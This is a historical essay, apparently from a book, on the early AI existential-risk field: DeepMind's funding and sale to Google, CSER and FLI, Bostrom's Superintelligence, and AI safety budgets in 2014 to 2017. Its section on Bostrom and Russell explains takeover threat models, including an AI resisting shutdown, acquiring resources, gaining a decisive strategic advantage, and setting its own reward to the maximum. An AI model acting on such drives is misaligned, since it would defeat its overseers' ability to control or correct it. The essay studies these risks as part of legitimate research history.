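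Musk, an investor, came to the subject of AI risk through Hassabis. According to Readly's *The control key* (2023), the two met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory. Over a meal there, Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to that list of threats.

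Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and in another AI company, Vicarious. In a 2014 television interview quoted by Fortune (2017), he said he had invested to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than for profit. That was a more modest aim than Tallinn's, because an investor can learn about a company's work without being able to change it. After the sale, Musk said that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to favour national and perhaps international regulation. CSER, whose advisory board he had joined, reported these remarks. In January 2015 he gave FLI $10 million to distribute for AI safety research.

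### The sale to Google and the ethics board

Google announced its purchase of DeepMind on 26 January 2014. Reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million; Hodson gives $600 million and says Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000 per cent. Facebook had also been interested. Hassabis did not have to sell, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had a plan to fund research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating terms he hoped would let DeepMind keep control of its work.

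One of those terms was an ethics board. Popular Science reported in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* that Google had agreed to create the board as a condition of the deal, but said it had no idea what that meant. The companies had not announced the board, and the public heard of it only because somebody told the news site The Information. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked whether the deal was connected to the seven robotics companies that Google had bought in December alone, one of which had contracts with the American military. They could not tell whether DeepMind wanted the board as a routine precaution or as a last attempt to save humanity from extinction.

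Three years later, senior people at DeepMind had confirmed that the board existed and cited it as evidence that they took ethics seriously, but the company would not tell The Guardian who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. In October 2017 DeepMind set up a research group to publish work on bias, automation and other effects of AI on society, as reported in *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017). That group studied AI in general and had no evident power over what DeepMind built.

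In 2019, Hodson gave the fullest account of the original agreement. A person familiar with the deal said the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. It gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. If that is accurate, the promise had more legal force than outsiders supposed. But the account depends on anonymous sources, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about it. A second source said all three founders sat on the board, so it was at least partly a way for them to keep control rather than a form of independent oversight.

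DeepMind kept secret the membership of the board responsible for what it considered its most dangerous technology, but it was more open about its work for hospitals, which needed confidential patient records. Suleyman appointed a named panel of well-known figures from British health care and technology to review that work. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, which Hodson took as a sign that DeepMind might not stay separate for long.

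The founders kept asking for more independence. They proposed a partial spin-off or a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, and Google ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh 2021), a summary of a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether this board replaced the one promised in 2014 or whether the contract Hodson described remained in force. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

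### Whether investing bought influence over safety

The argument for investing is that somebody will pay for AI development anyway, so the shareholders should include people who care about the risks. Such shareholders hear of plans early, may get a seat on the board, and can support cautious founders against investors who want quick returns. Legg's 2009 proposal was a more ambitious version of this idea. Its parent organisation would have been able to cut off a team's money, which an investor with 1 per cent of the shares cannot do.

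The objection is that the money also speeds up the work. Tallinn's answer was that he was displacing other people's money. That is true only if other investors were ready to buy the same shares. In that case his money did not speed DeepMind up, but a company with other willing investors has little reason to accept one investor's conditions. If nobody else was willing, he had more bargaining power, but his money also paid for progress that would otherwise have come later or not at all. So an investor who wants a lot of influence will usually have to accept some acceleration. The main exception is a company whose founders already share the investor's concern and prefer that investor to others. DeepMind, with Legg among its founders, may have been such a company.

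The objection is strongest for the first funding round. Thiel supplied most of the money, and Hassabis would hardly have spent a year seeking a minute with him if other backers had been easy to find. Thiel wanted AGI sooner, so his investment doesn't show whether investing for the sake of safety is effective, but it does show that the networks around the Singularity Institute could speed up AI development. Tallinn and Musk invested later, when DeepMind's reputation was growing quickly and it could probably have found the money elsewhere, so they are unlikely to have sped it up much.

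There is also little sign that the two investors made DeepMind safer. Legg, who went on to lead its technical safety team, had been worried about AI long before either of them invested. The ethics board came out of the founders' negotiations with Google, and no published account credits an investor with the idea. Tallinn may have argued for such safeguards in private as a director. But the sale ended any formal power the investors had, because Google became the only shareholder.

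The founders had much more bargaining power than any small investor, but they too lost some of it after Google bought the company. In 2013 they had cash, another interested buyer and researchers whom Google badly wanted. After the sale they needed Google's money every year. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, about 140 times what it had raised at the start, and £477 million in 2019. Hodson thought the researchers' loyalty to Hassabis still gave him considerable power over Google. He may well have used it to protect the research programme, but it did not win him the independence he asked for.

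Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he thought his strategy had failed. Hassabis, now running Google's AI research, was still worried in 2026 about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He said they were in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He called for regulation that could keep pace with the technology, much as Musk had after the sale.

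## New centres in Cambridge and Boston, and a bestselling book, 2012 to 2014

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who invested in DeepMind, also helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston in these years. Both opened with eminent supporters and hardly any staff. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument about AI to readers who had never heard of any of the institutes.

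### CSER, a centre without researchers

In 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden 2015), Price asked Tallinn what he did these days, and Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to get people to take the risk from AI seriously. In his pessimistic moments, Tallinn thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease, according to the University of Cambridge. Price was intrigued that someone so successful in the software industry thought this. Tallinn later said he had been feeling unusually gloomy that day, Sophie McBain reported in a 2014 *New Statesman* article republished by the Oxford Martin School.

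Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, whose 2003 book *Our Final Century* had put humanity's chance of surviving to 2100 at 50 per cent. The three men agreed to set up a centre. Their website went online in June 2012 and the university publicised the plan in November. Under Rees's influence, the centre soon covered synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering as well as AI.

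Price admitted that some of these ideas sounded like science fiction, and thought this added to the danger if it made academics avoid risks that were real. The founders therefore chose advisers who were "extremely well-respected to counter any perception of flakiness". By August 2013 they included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Karnofsky had complained a year earlier that no eminent expert clearly endorsed the Singularity Institute's arguments. CSER now had many eminent advisers, but joining an advisory board shows only that someone thinks a subject deserves study, not that they accept anyone's estimate of the danger.

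CSER's famous names did not bring in money. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) who began working for CSER in November 2012, told Hebden that people wrongly assumed a university would simply pay for a centre with famous people in it. According to GiveWell's notes, in September 2013 CSER had a board and one employee, whom it shared with FHI. The three founders all had other full-time jobs.

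CSER and FHI made their first grant application in January 2013, asking the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The bid passed the first two rounds and failed in the last. Ó hÉigeartaigh called it "nearly approved" in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). Reviewers had ranked it highly, but it was a large request for something that was not an established discipline. FHI had faced the same difficulty when it began, and had overcome it with James Martin's gift.

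CSER had no patron on that scale. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that the work outlined in a large recent application would cost about £5 million and employ eight or nine postdoctoral researchers. In April 2014 the centre had what remained of £60,000 from Tallinn, another £24,000 that let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge and work there four days a week, and a promise of £50,000 a year for three years, which was £20,000 a year less than the cost of one researcher.

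Even so, the centre could bring people together. At a seminar in early 2015, two biologists debated experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard multiplied the small chance of an accidental release by the death toll of the resulting pandemic, which might exceed a billion. He concluded that a year of this research in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, a co-author of one of the original studies, answered that governments needed to know which mutations were dangerous before they spent millions on antiviral drugs or on culling poultry. Lipsitch told Hebden that the work would be too dangerous even if his figure was off by up to a factor of 1,000.

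By March 2015 the centre had raised enough to advertise for up to four postdoctoral researchers (CSER, 2015). The first started that September, almost three years after the university's announcement. *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a page on the Templeton World Charity Foundation's website, lists a three-year grant of $2,744,668 that began in October. By August 2016 CSER had grown from one researcher to eight, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2016). Most of its grants did not allow it to hire managers or fundraisers, and without new grants its funding would end in September 2018.

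### The Future of Life Institute

FLI avoided most of these problems at first because it relied on volunteers. Its president was Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had written a paper with Bostrom in 2005 on the likelihood of a doomsday catastrophe. The other founders were Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and two graduate students, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark. They recruited helpers among young scholars in the Boston area. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while FLI's *Our history* gives May.

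FLI held its public launch in an MIT lecture hall on 24 May. The actor Alan Alda chaired a panel on the benefits and risks of technology, which Tegmark (2014) described in *FLI launch event @ MIT*. Church spoke about synthetic biology and the physicist Frank Wilczek about AI and autonomous weapons. Other speakers covered personal genetics and the economic effects of automation, and Tallinn was also on the panel. AI was one of several subjects, as it had been at FHI's 2008 conference, but by 2015 FLI described human-level AI as its current focus.

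The new institutes were closely connected to the old ones. Church advised CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that people at FHI had advised and supported both new centres. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's statement of CSER's achievements for a national research assessment, counts FLI among the organisations the centre influenced and cites a testimonial from FLI's president. Tallinn co-founded both CSER and FLI, so it is hard to tell what CSER itself contributed. He also told McBain that he had given "a couple of million dollars" to eight groups in Britain and the United States. The spread of institutes from Oxford to Cambridge and Boston was therefore less a sign of independent agreement than it appeared.

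FLI could start work without first paying a research staff. Within eight months of its launch, it had held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and received $10 million from Elon Musk.

### What *Superintelligence* argued

Bostrom's argument covered how fast machines might progress, what goals a machine might have and how it would pursue them. First, he argued that once a machine was about as capable as a person, it might quickly become far more capable. A machine better than people at programming could improve its own software, and the improved version could make further improvements. I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, had called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

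Bostrom thought a fast or medium-paced transition more likely than a slow one. He did not rule out a slow one, because the first machine to match a person might already need an expensive supercomputer, and its builders could not then cheaply buy a thousand times more computing power. If the transition was fast, the first superintelligence might gain what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it shape the future as it liked.

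By the orthogonality thesis, a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very clever machine need not be benevolent. Bostrom thought it would be technically much easier to build a machine that cared only about calculating the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford who advised GiveWell, made the related argument from machine learning that a system can discover its false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but might never encounter evidence that its values are wrong.

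The instrumental convergence thesis explains why even a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. A machine calculating pi could always use more computers, and so more energy and raw materials. It would also have a reason to remove anything that might stop it, including people, who might try to switch it off and whose atoms it could use. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI told to maximise a factory's output of paperclips converts the Earth, and then much of the observable universe, into paperclips. The AI may know exactly what its owners meant, but it pursues the goal they gave it.

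The argument depends heavily on how quickly machines would go from human level to something far beyond it. If that took decades, people would probably see weaker systems pursue bad goals first and could learn to correct them. No single machine would be likely to get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. GiveWell noted that chess programs took decades to progress from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. It also noted that humans evolved from their hominid ancestors in relatively little time, so the gain in intelligence may have been small in absolute terms, yet it gave them enormous power over other species. Neither comparison is conclusive, because chess programs did not improve themselves and evolution may be a poor guide to engineering.

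### Who listened

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, according to Ough. Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator and would soon help found OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risk from AI. Tim Urban, a popular blogger, summarised much of it for lay readers in two long posts. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

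Some prominent people were interested in the risk before the book came out, so its influence is easy to overstate. Hawking had joined CSER's advisory board by August 2013, and Musk had heard about the danger from Demis Hassabis in 2012. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, was also involved before publication. In April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed this to FHI's efforts to raise awareness of the risk among academics and companies. The book is more likely to have persuaded Gates and Altman, though their praise does not prove that it did. It was probably most useful to people who were already worried, as a detailed statement of the argument, from a university press, that they could recommend to others.

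GiveWell's change of mind is better documented. Its co-founder Karnofsky rejected the Singularity Institute's case in 2012. Early in 2014 its staff interviewed three senior computer scientists, Russell, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, to help find out why mainstream researchers had not engaged with the subject. In August 2015 GiveWell recommended Bostrom's book as the most detailed argument for one risk. It did not endorse everything in the book, but it thought the danger plausible enough, and the stakes large enough, to justify preparing.

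### The view inside AI research

Some AI researchers had considered the question before Bostrom's book. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, held a panel on the long-term future of AI, chaired by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell. The subgroup on the pace and control of AI reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and some of its members wanted a better definition of the term. The subgroup still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to avoid unexpected outcomes, which can be harmful even if software never improves itself.

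Stanford University launched its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence in 2014. The organisers listed the loss of control of AI systems as a subject for study, including the possibility of a superintelligence threatening humanity. They asked whether such outcomes were possible and how they might come about.

Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled some of the most cited authors in AI, members of a professional organisation, and people who had attended conferences on AI and its future. They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Many respondents thought there was a substantial chance of such a machine within 10 to 40 years, and many gave it a 10 per cent chance within 10 years.

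The choice of groups to survey weakens these results. People who attend a conference about the future of AI probably think advanced AI is more likely, or nearer, than their colleagues do. This objection applies less to the most cited authors, but those who found the question silly had more reason not to answer. GiveWell had not vetted the forecasts and thought that doing so would be hard. It used them only to support the modest claim that very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon.

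Bostrom said at the book's London launch that the consensus among experts was for human-level AI within 50 years. But Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that some leading developers expected it in 30 or 40 years, while others thought it might take 300.

### "The Myth of AI" and Russell's reply

In 2014 the website Edge.org published a discussion called "The Myth of AI", in which many contributors dismissed the danger from AI. GiveWell considered the discussion representative of the objections it had come across, and found those objections largely unconvincing. Some contributors attacked the idea that machines would become conscious and turn on people out of emotions such as hatred. Russell, who also took part, agreed that this was a poor argument, as were crude extrapolations from the growth of computing power. But he thought the critics had ignored the better arguments of Bostrom and others.

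Russell's own version requires only a machine that is very good at making decisions, not a conscious one. The objective its designers give it may not match what people value, which is very hard to specify. A capable enough machine will also try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it to do its task. Russell explained that a machine optimising an objective that depends on only *k* of a situation's *n* variables will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so can gain it a little more on the *k* that count. A driverless taxi told only to minimise journey time, for example, would drive as fast as the car could go, whatever the risk to the passenger. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

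Russell had told GiveWell in February 2014 that training the machine with rewards instead of writing down an objective only moves the problem, because somebody must still define the conditions for a reward.

The optimisation argument is a good answer to critics who thought that the danger required malice, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to do about the danger. Russell wrote that there was no need for proof, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". Many other dangers would meet that very low standard, and Karnofsky had rejected appeals to tiny probabilities in 2012 for much the same reason. The argument also doesn't show how soon such machines will exist or how quickly they will improve.

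GiveWell's own doubts were harder to answer than most of those on Edge.org. One was that being much cleverer than people might bring less power than Bostrom assumed. Another was that a machine might set its own reward signal to the maximum, which would make it useless to its owners but not necessarily dangerous to anyone else. A third was that if the greatest risks were decades away, researchers who understood the technology better would do the important work later, and much of the work done in 2015 would be wasted. GiveWell replied that a mature research field takes many years to build, that some of the risks might arrive early, and that some of the research would help with nearer problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

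Dario Amodei, another of GiveWell's scientific advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a government might use advanced AI to run its military strategy, and that a rival expecting this might no longer trust its own nuclear deterrent. This could happen even if the AI did not have the wrong goals. Amodei thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not made it a major focus, but GiveWell thought it might matter as much as the loss of control that Bostrom had described.

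## Who worked on existential risk around 2015, and on what budgets

In 2015 the two largest groups working on existential risk, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), each had a budget of $1 million to $2 million. AI developers already paid for about a fifth of the work on AI safety, though that estimate is based on rough guesses about two or three people.

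### The groups and their staff

People considering donating to existential risk research made lists of the groups involved, though nobody took a proper census at the time. In 2013 Carl Shulman named five groups to GiveWell. Open Philanthropy listed seven in February 2014, and GiveWell listed five in August 2015, counting only those concerned with AI. A few months later, *The 2015 x-risk ecosystem* (Critch, 2015) described seven largely separate organisations and projects. Andrew Critch had left a job in algorithmic stock trading that year and spent seven weeks visiting people in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley to decide where to donate and work.

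Only FHI, MIRI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) appear on all four lists. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not exist when Shulman and Open Philanthropy made their lists. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) appears only on the two early lists. Critch left it out because its staff worked in different places, with no office to visit, and because he had had little contact with them.

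| Group | Place | Staff | Money | Disciplines | Main topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford | 12 full-time equivalents (2013) | $1.1m budget (2013) | Philosophy, mathematics, science | Macrostrategy, increasingly AI |
| MIRI | Berkeley | 7 research fellows (end of 2016) | $1.24m revenue (2014); $1.65m spending (2015) | Mathematics, formal logic | Technical AI safety |
| CSER | Cambridge | 1 researcher and a manager (late 2015) | $2.7m grant for three years from October 2015 | Philosophy, natural sciences | Several risks, including AI and biotechnology |
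| FLI | Boston area | Volunteers | $10m from Elon Musk, to pass on as grants | Physics, AI | AI |
| GCRI | United States, no office | – | – | Risk analysis | Catastrophic risks in general |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Stockholm | – | – | Policy | Catastrophic risks in general |
| Global Priorities Project | Oxford | – | – | Policy | Policy on existential risk |

The dashes mark figures missing from all the lists. Even GiveWell could give budgets for only two of its five organisations, and its figure for FHI was two years old. The missing budgets must have been small. In 2014, Open Philanthropy thought that FHI and MIRI were the largest groups, at about $1.1 million each, and that all the groups' budgets added up to a few million dollars. That leaves perhaps one or two million for the other groups combined.

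The staff figures in the table add up to about 21 people, and AI developers employed the equivalent of two or three more. The total is rough because the figures are from different years. Adding the staff of the three smallest groups and FLI's volunteers would bring it to the few dozen that people usually mention.

Critch reported that FHI, CSER and FLI had each received between $5 million and $10 million in grants in 2015, and that by the end of the year hiring and training people had become harder for them than paying them. Those sums are much larger than the annual budgets in the table, but grants usually cover several years. Adding the three together would also count some money twice, because FLI's was meant for other organisations, including FHI. MIRI, by contrast, had about $1.5 million a year from private donors and more researchers ready to join than it could afford.

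Grants could leave a group with ample money for research but little for operations. Gaensbauer (2016), in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, reported that most of FHI's funding was for research only, and that its assistant director, Niel Bowerman, relied on private donations to run its operations. CSER had the same difficulty. A small gift to pay for an administrator might therefore have helped these groups more than another large research grant.

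Much of the community on Critch's list did work other than research. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in the Berkeley area taught workshops on clear thinking and helped MIRI recruit. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, persuaded people that existential risk was worth a career. The Global Priorities Project, also part of the centre, was beginning to work on policy. Critch thought the policy groups would become much more valuable once there were enough researchers for them to consult.

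### Spending on AI safety from 2014 to 2017

The most detailed estimate of spending is AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar, who had worked on the Global Priorities Project. Farquhar counted the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated that part from its list of projects. He tried to record money in the year people did the work rather than the year a donor announced the grant.

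| Year | Total | Spent by AI developers | Developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | none | 0% |
| 2015 | $3.28m | $0.70m | 21% |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $1.60m | 24% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | $2.10m | 20% |

In 2014 the field consisted of MIRI, which spent $0.95 million, and FHI, which spent $0.80 million on AI-related work. The spending total for 2015 is the sum of only six items.

| Organisation | Spending in 2015 | Share |
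|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.65m | 50% |
| FHI | $0.80m | 24% |
| DeepMind | $0.40m | 12% |
| OpenAI | $0.15m | 5% |
| Google Brain | $0.15m | 5% |
| FHI's new centre for AI strategy | $0.13m | 4% |
| Total | $3.28m | 100% |

AI developers' share of the field's total budget rose from zero to a fifth in one year. Their budget and MIRI's each grew by $0.70 million, and together these increases account for nearly all of the field's growth.

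But Farquhar did not know what the developers spent, so he estimated it. After talking to some of their researchers and to people outside, he guessed how much time each researcher spent on safety and multiplied it by an assumed cost of $300,000 a year for pay, overheads and computing power. At that rate, $0.70 million covers about 2.3 full-time researchers: one and a third at DeepMind, and half of one each at OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory. The developers' share would fall from 21 to 12 per cent if the true cost was $150,000, and rise to 28 per cent if Farquhar overlooked one full-time researcher.

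The OpenAI entry is the hardest to defend. OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, and Critch left it off his list a month later because "it sort of doesn't exist yet". OpenAI could hardly have paid for half a year of one researcher's work in the few weeks left in 2015. Without its entry, the share is 18 per cent. The conclusion that AI developers had begun to pay for safety research in 2015 is still sound, because DeepMind's part is the largest and DeepMind had existed for five years, but the exact fraction is not very reliable.

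The treatment of grants matters more to the total. FLI awarded its first grants in 2015, but universities often take months to release such money. Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent none of it in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. The exception is the Oxford strategy centre, as some of the money it received through FLI appears under 2015. Gaensbauer estimated that AI safety received between $5 million and $10 million in 2015, two or three times Farquhar's total. The two figures are compatible because a grant made in one year pays for work in the next three.

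This also explains much of the doubling in 2016. Total spending rose by $3.28 million, of which roughly $1.8 million went to small projects with FLI grants, mostly at universities. If Farquhar had counted grants when FLI awarded them, most of the increase would have appeared a year earlier. Because the grants came from one competition, they would also run out at about the same time, and Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018.

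The forecast for 2017 overstates growth for a different reason. Farquhar included $1 million for CFAR in it but counted none of the $920,000 that CFAR spent in 2015. Critch put CFAR's annual budget at only about $0.5 million. The field was so small that a disagreement about this one training organisation can shift the yearly total by a tenth.

Farquhar's list also omits CSER entirely and FLI for 2015, the year in which FLI organised a conference and ran a grant competition. He excluded computer scientists who worked on verifying software, explaining the decisions of AI systems or keeping machines under control, unless they thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Some of that research was surely relevant, but he left it out because it is hard to judge how relevant it was or to find out what it cost.

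Money is an imperfect measure of effort, as AI Impacts acknowledged. When a researcher leaves a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI, the estimated cost of that person's work may rise tenfold, although the research may be much the same. Several researchers made such moves in 2016. The difference was much smaller for MIRI, which spent $1.75 million in 2016 and had seven research fellows at the end of the year. That comes to $250,000 per fellow, including all the costs of running the institute, which is close to what Farquhar assumed for a developer.

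In 2015 MIRI accounted for 70 per cent of spending on technical AI safety. Its programme placed little emphasis on deep learning, the method of training large layered neural networks that DeepMind and its competitors relied on. Most of the money for technical safety work was therefore going to theory that did not depend on how companies were then building AI. MIRI wanted results that would apply to whatever design eventually succeeded, but the field had very few alternatives if MIRI's approach failed.

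### Was existential risk neglected?

Many people in the community argued for giving to existential risk work because it was neglected. If few people work on an important problem, the best opportunities are probably still open, and the next dollar should achieve more than in a crowded field. Critch considered every group on his list a better use of money than GiveWell's top charities, because existential risk was so important and neglected and he thought the groups were making progress.

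In a 2013 article, Nick Bostrom tried to show that academics were neglecting existential risk. He counted papers in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found far fewer on human extinction than on subjects such as dung beetles and snowboarding. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called the complaint "amusingly wrong-headed", arguing that somebody will always devote a career to any topic that exists. That doesn't answer Bostrom, who could accept that people study beetles and still want more people to study extinction.

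A better objection is that such counts depend on the search terms. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) repeated the exercise with Google Scholar, for papers since the start of 2018. "Dung beetle" and its plural produced 1,830 results and "human extinction" 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second figure to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts brought it to 1,180. Extinction took the lead when bare citations were excluded, because this cut the beetle total to 1,080 and hardly affected the other. But a check of some of the papers reversed the result again, since all the beetle papers were about beetles and many of the others were unrelated to human extinction.

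Bostrom's ranking probably still holds, but it is weak evidence of neglect. Governments spend far more on preventing catastrophes than on beetles, and hardly any of that spending leads to a paper containing the phrase "human extinction". The comparison is better evidence about academic careers. A student who wants to study beetles can set traps in a nearby park and follow a professor's methods, while one who wanted to study extinction in 2015 had few courses, established methods or professors to learn from.

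Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made a more careful count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. They then clustered the documents by shared references, giving less weight to widely cited ones. This separated papers about the end of civilisation from papers that used "existential risk" for something else, such as an illness. After discarding irrelevant clusters, they had ten left, containing 1,105 documents.

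The literature on existential risk grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Growth at a constant percentage rate would mean about 30 in 2015, worldwide and covering every kind of catastrophe. These counts include some papers that mention existential risk only in passing, so fewer were mainly about it.

A small group of authors wrote a large part of this literature, including most of the documents in the cluster of foundational texts. Many of the most prolific authors worked at four institutes, including FHI, CSER and GCRI. About 60 per cent of the publications came from authors in the United States and Britain. Jehn and colleagues estimated from first names that around 75 per cent of the authors were men, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman. These figures cover the whole period up to 2024. The field was younger and smaller in 2015, so it was probably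 at least as concentrated then.

This count misses people who study the same dangers under other names, as any count by label does. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although scholars have studied it for about as long as climate change.

Such a count leaves out a great deal of spending. Billions of dollars a year went on nuclear risk, and governments had spent billions on defence against biological weapons and epidemics. *A case for climate change as a top funding priority* puts spending on climate change at around $640 billion a year. The post is not about 2015, and most of the money presumably goes on things like cleaner energy rather than on the small chance of an extreme outcome. Even so, no plausible correction would bring the figure near the $3.28 million that Farquhar found for AI safety.

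The gap is much smaller if one compares only private donors. The Skoll Global Threats Fund made roughly $10 million in grants in 2011, mainly for climate change, according to Open Philanthropy. It also supported work on nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, written in the 2020s, puts all philanthropic funding for nuclear security at perhaps only $30 million a year. That is about nine times the AI safety total for 2015, whereas the government budgets are hundreds or thousands of times that total. By this measure, AI was the risk private donors neglected most, but nuclear war was not far behind.

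Shulman told GiveWell in 2013 that philanthropists in this area cared more about catastrophes in general than about existential risk, and that no major philanthropist seemed to be giving mainly for the sake of the long-run future. Many effective altruists did care about the long-run future but gave little to the cause. Shulman thought this might be because nobody they trusted had recommended a place to give, and he expected a GiveWell recommendation to interest many of them.

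The strongest evidence that AI safety was neglected is how little was spent on it compared with AI itself. Google paid about $600 million for DeepMind in 2014, roughly 180 times what was spent on AI safety the following year. Gaensbauer quotes Stuart Russell's guess that industry had invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began in the 1950s. GiveWell also noted that the little attention AI safety got seldom came from machine learning experts.

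But a neglected problem is not always a good place for more money. It may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it, which was roughly Karnofsky's complaint about MIRI in 2012. Or the money may arrive faster than anybody can use it. After Musk's donation, the blogger Topher Hallquist became cautious about giving to existential risk work. Hallquist thought good opportunities for small donors were now harder to find, and that it might be better to wait and see what the new money achieved.

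Gaensbauer estimated that AI safety could have absorbed between $10 million and $25 million in 2016, when it spent $6.56 million by Farquhar's count. But the estimate relies on what the organisations hoped for. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, planned for a budget of $1.825 million but had described how MIRI might spend up to $6 million. Organisations nearly always have plans for more money, and those plans are weak evidence of how useful the extra work would be.

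AI safety was neglected in 2015, measured by either money or people. Nuclear war and climate change were not, except for research on how they might lead to extinction. Neglect was also becoming a weaker reason to donate, because three of the four main institutes now lacked suitable staff more than they lacked funds. The neglect did not last, and *Democratising Risk*, a later critique of the field, puts the philanthropic money for institutes of this kind at hundreds of millions of dollars.

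### The people who linked the groups

The groups were legally separate, but many of the same people, including Tallinn, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Musk, were involved in several of them. According to Critch, people who had met through CFAR's workshops founded FLI, and CFAR ran recruitment and training for MIRI and planned to do the same for FHI, CSER and FLI in 2016.

AI Impacts then consisted of two researchers, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who worked closely with both MIRI and FHI. Critch thought it too small to call an organisation. Bostrom's new centre for AI strategy in Oxford had $1.5 million from FLI. CSER was helping to launch the £10 million Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge.

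AI Watch, an online database of people and organisations in AI safety, lists seven affiliations each for Bostrom and Russell. They share four: CSER, FLI, MIRI and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Bostrom's list also includes Google DeepMind. The database combines connections from different years, and some of the bodies on Russell's list opened only after 2015, so it does not show which affiliations each man held in that year. An affiliation may also mean little more than being listed as an adviser. Still, the same two professors might have influenced all four shared organisations, so the opinions of those organisations may not have been independent.

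The field also had links to funders and governments. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, was a research analyst at GiveWell by August 2015. On its AI risk page, GiveWell recommended his collection of replies to sceptics and noted that he had not written it as part of his job. Jason Matheny, a former FHI scholar, managed programmes at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies.

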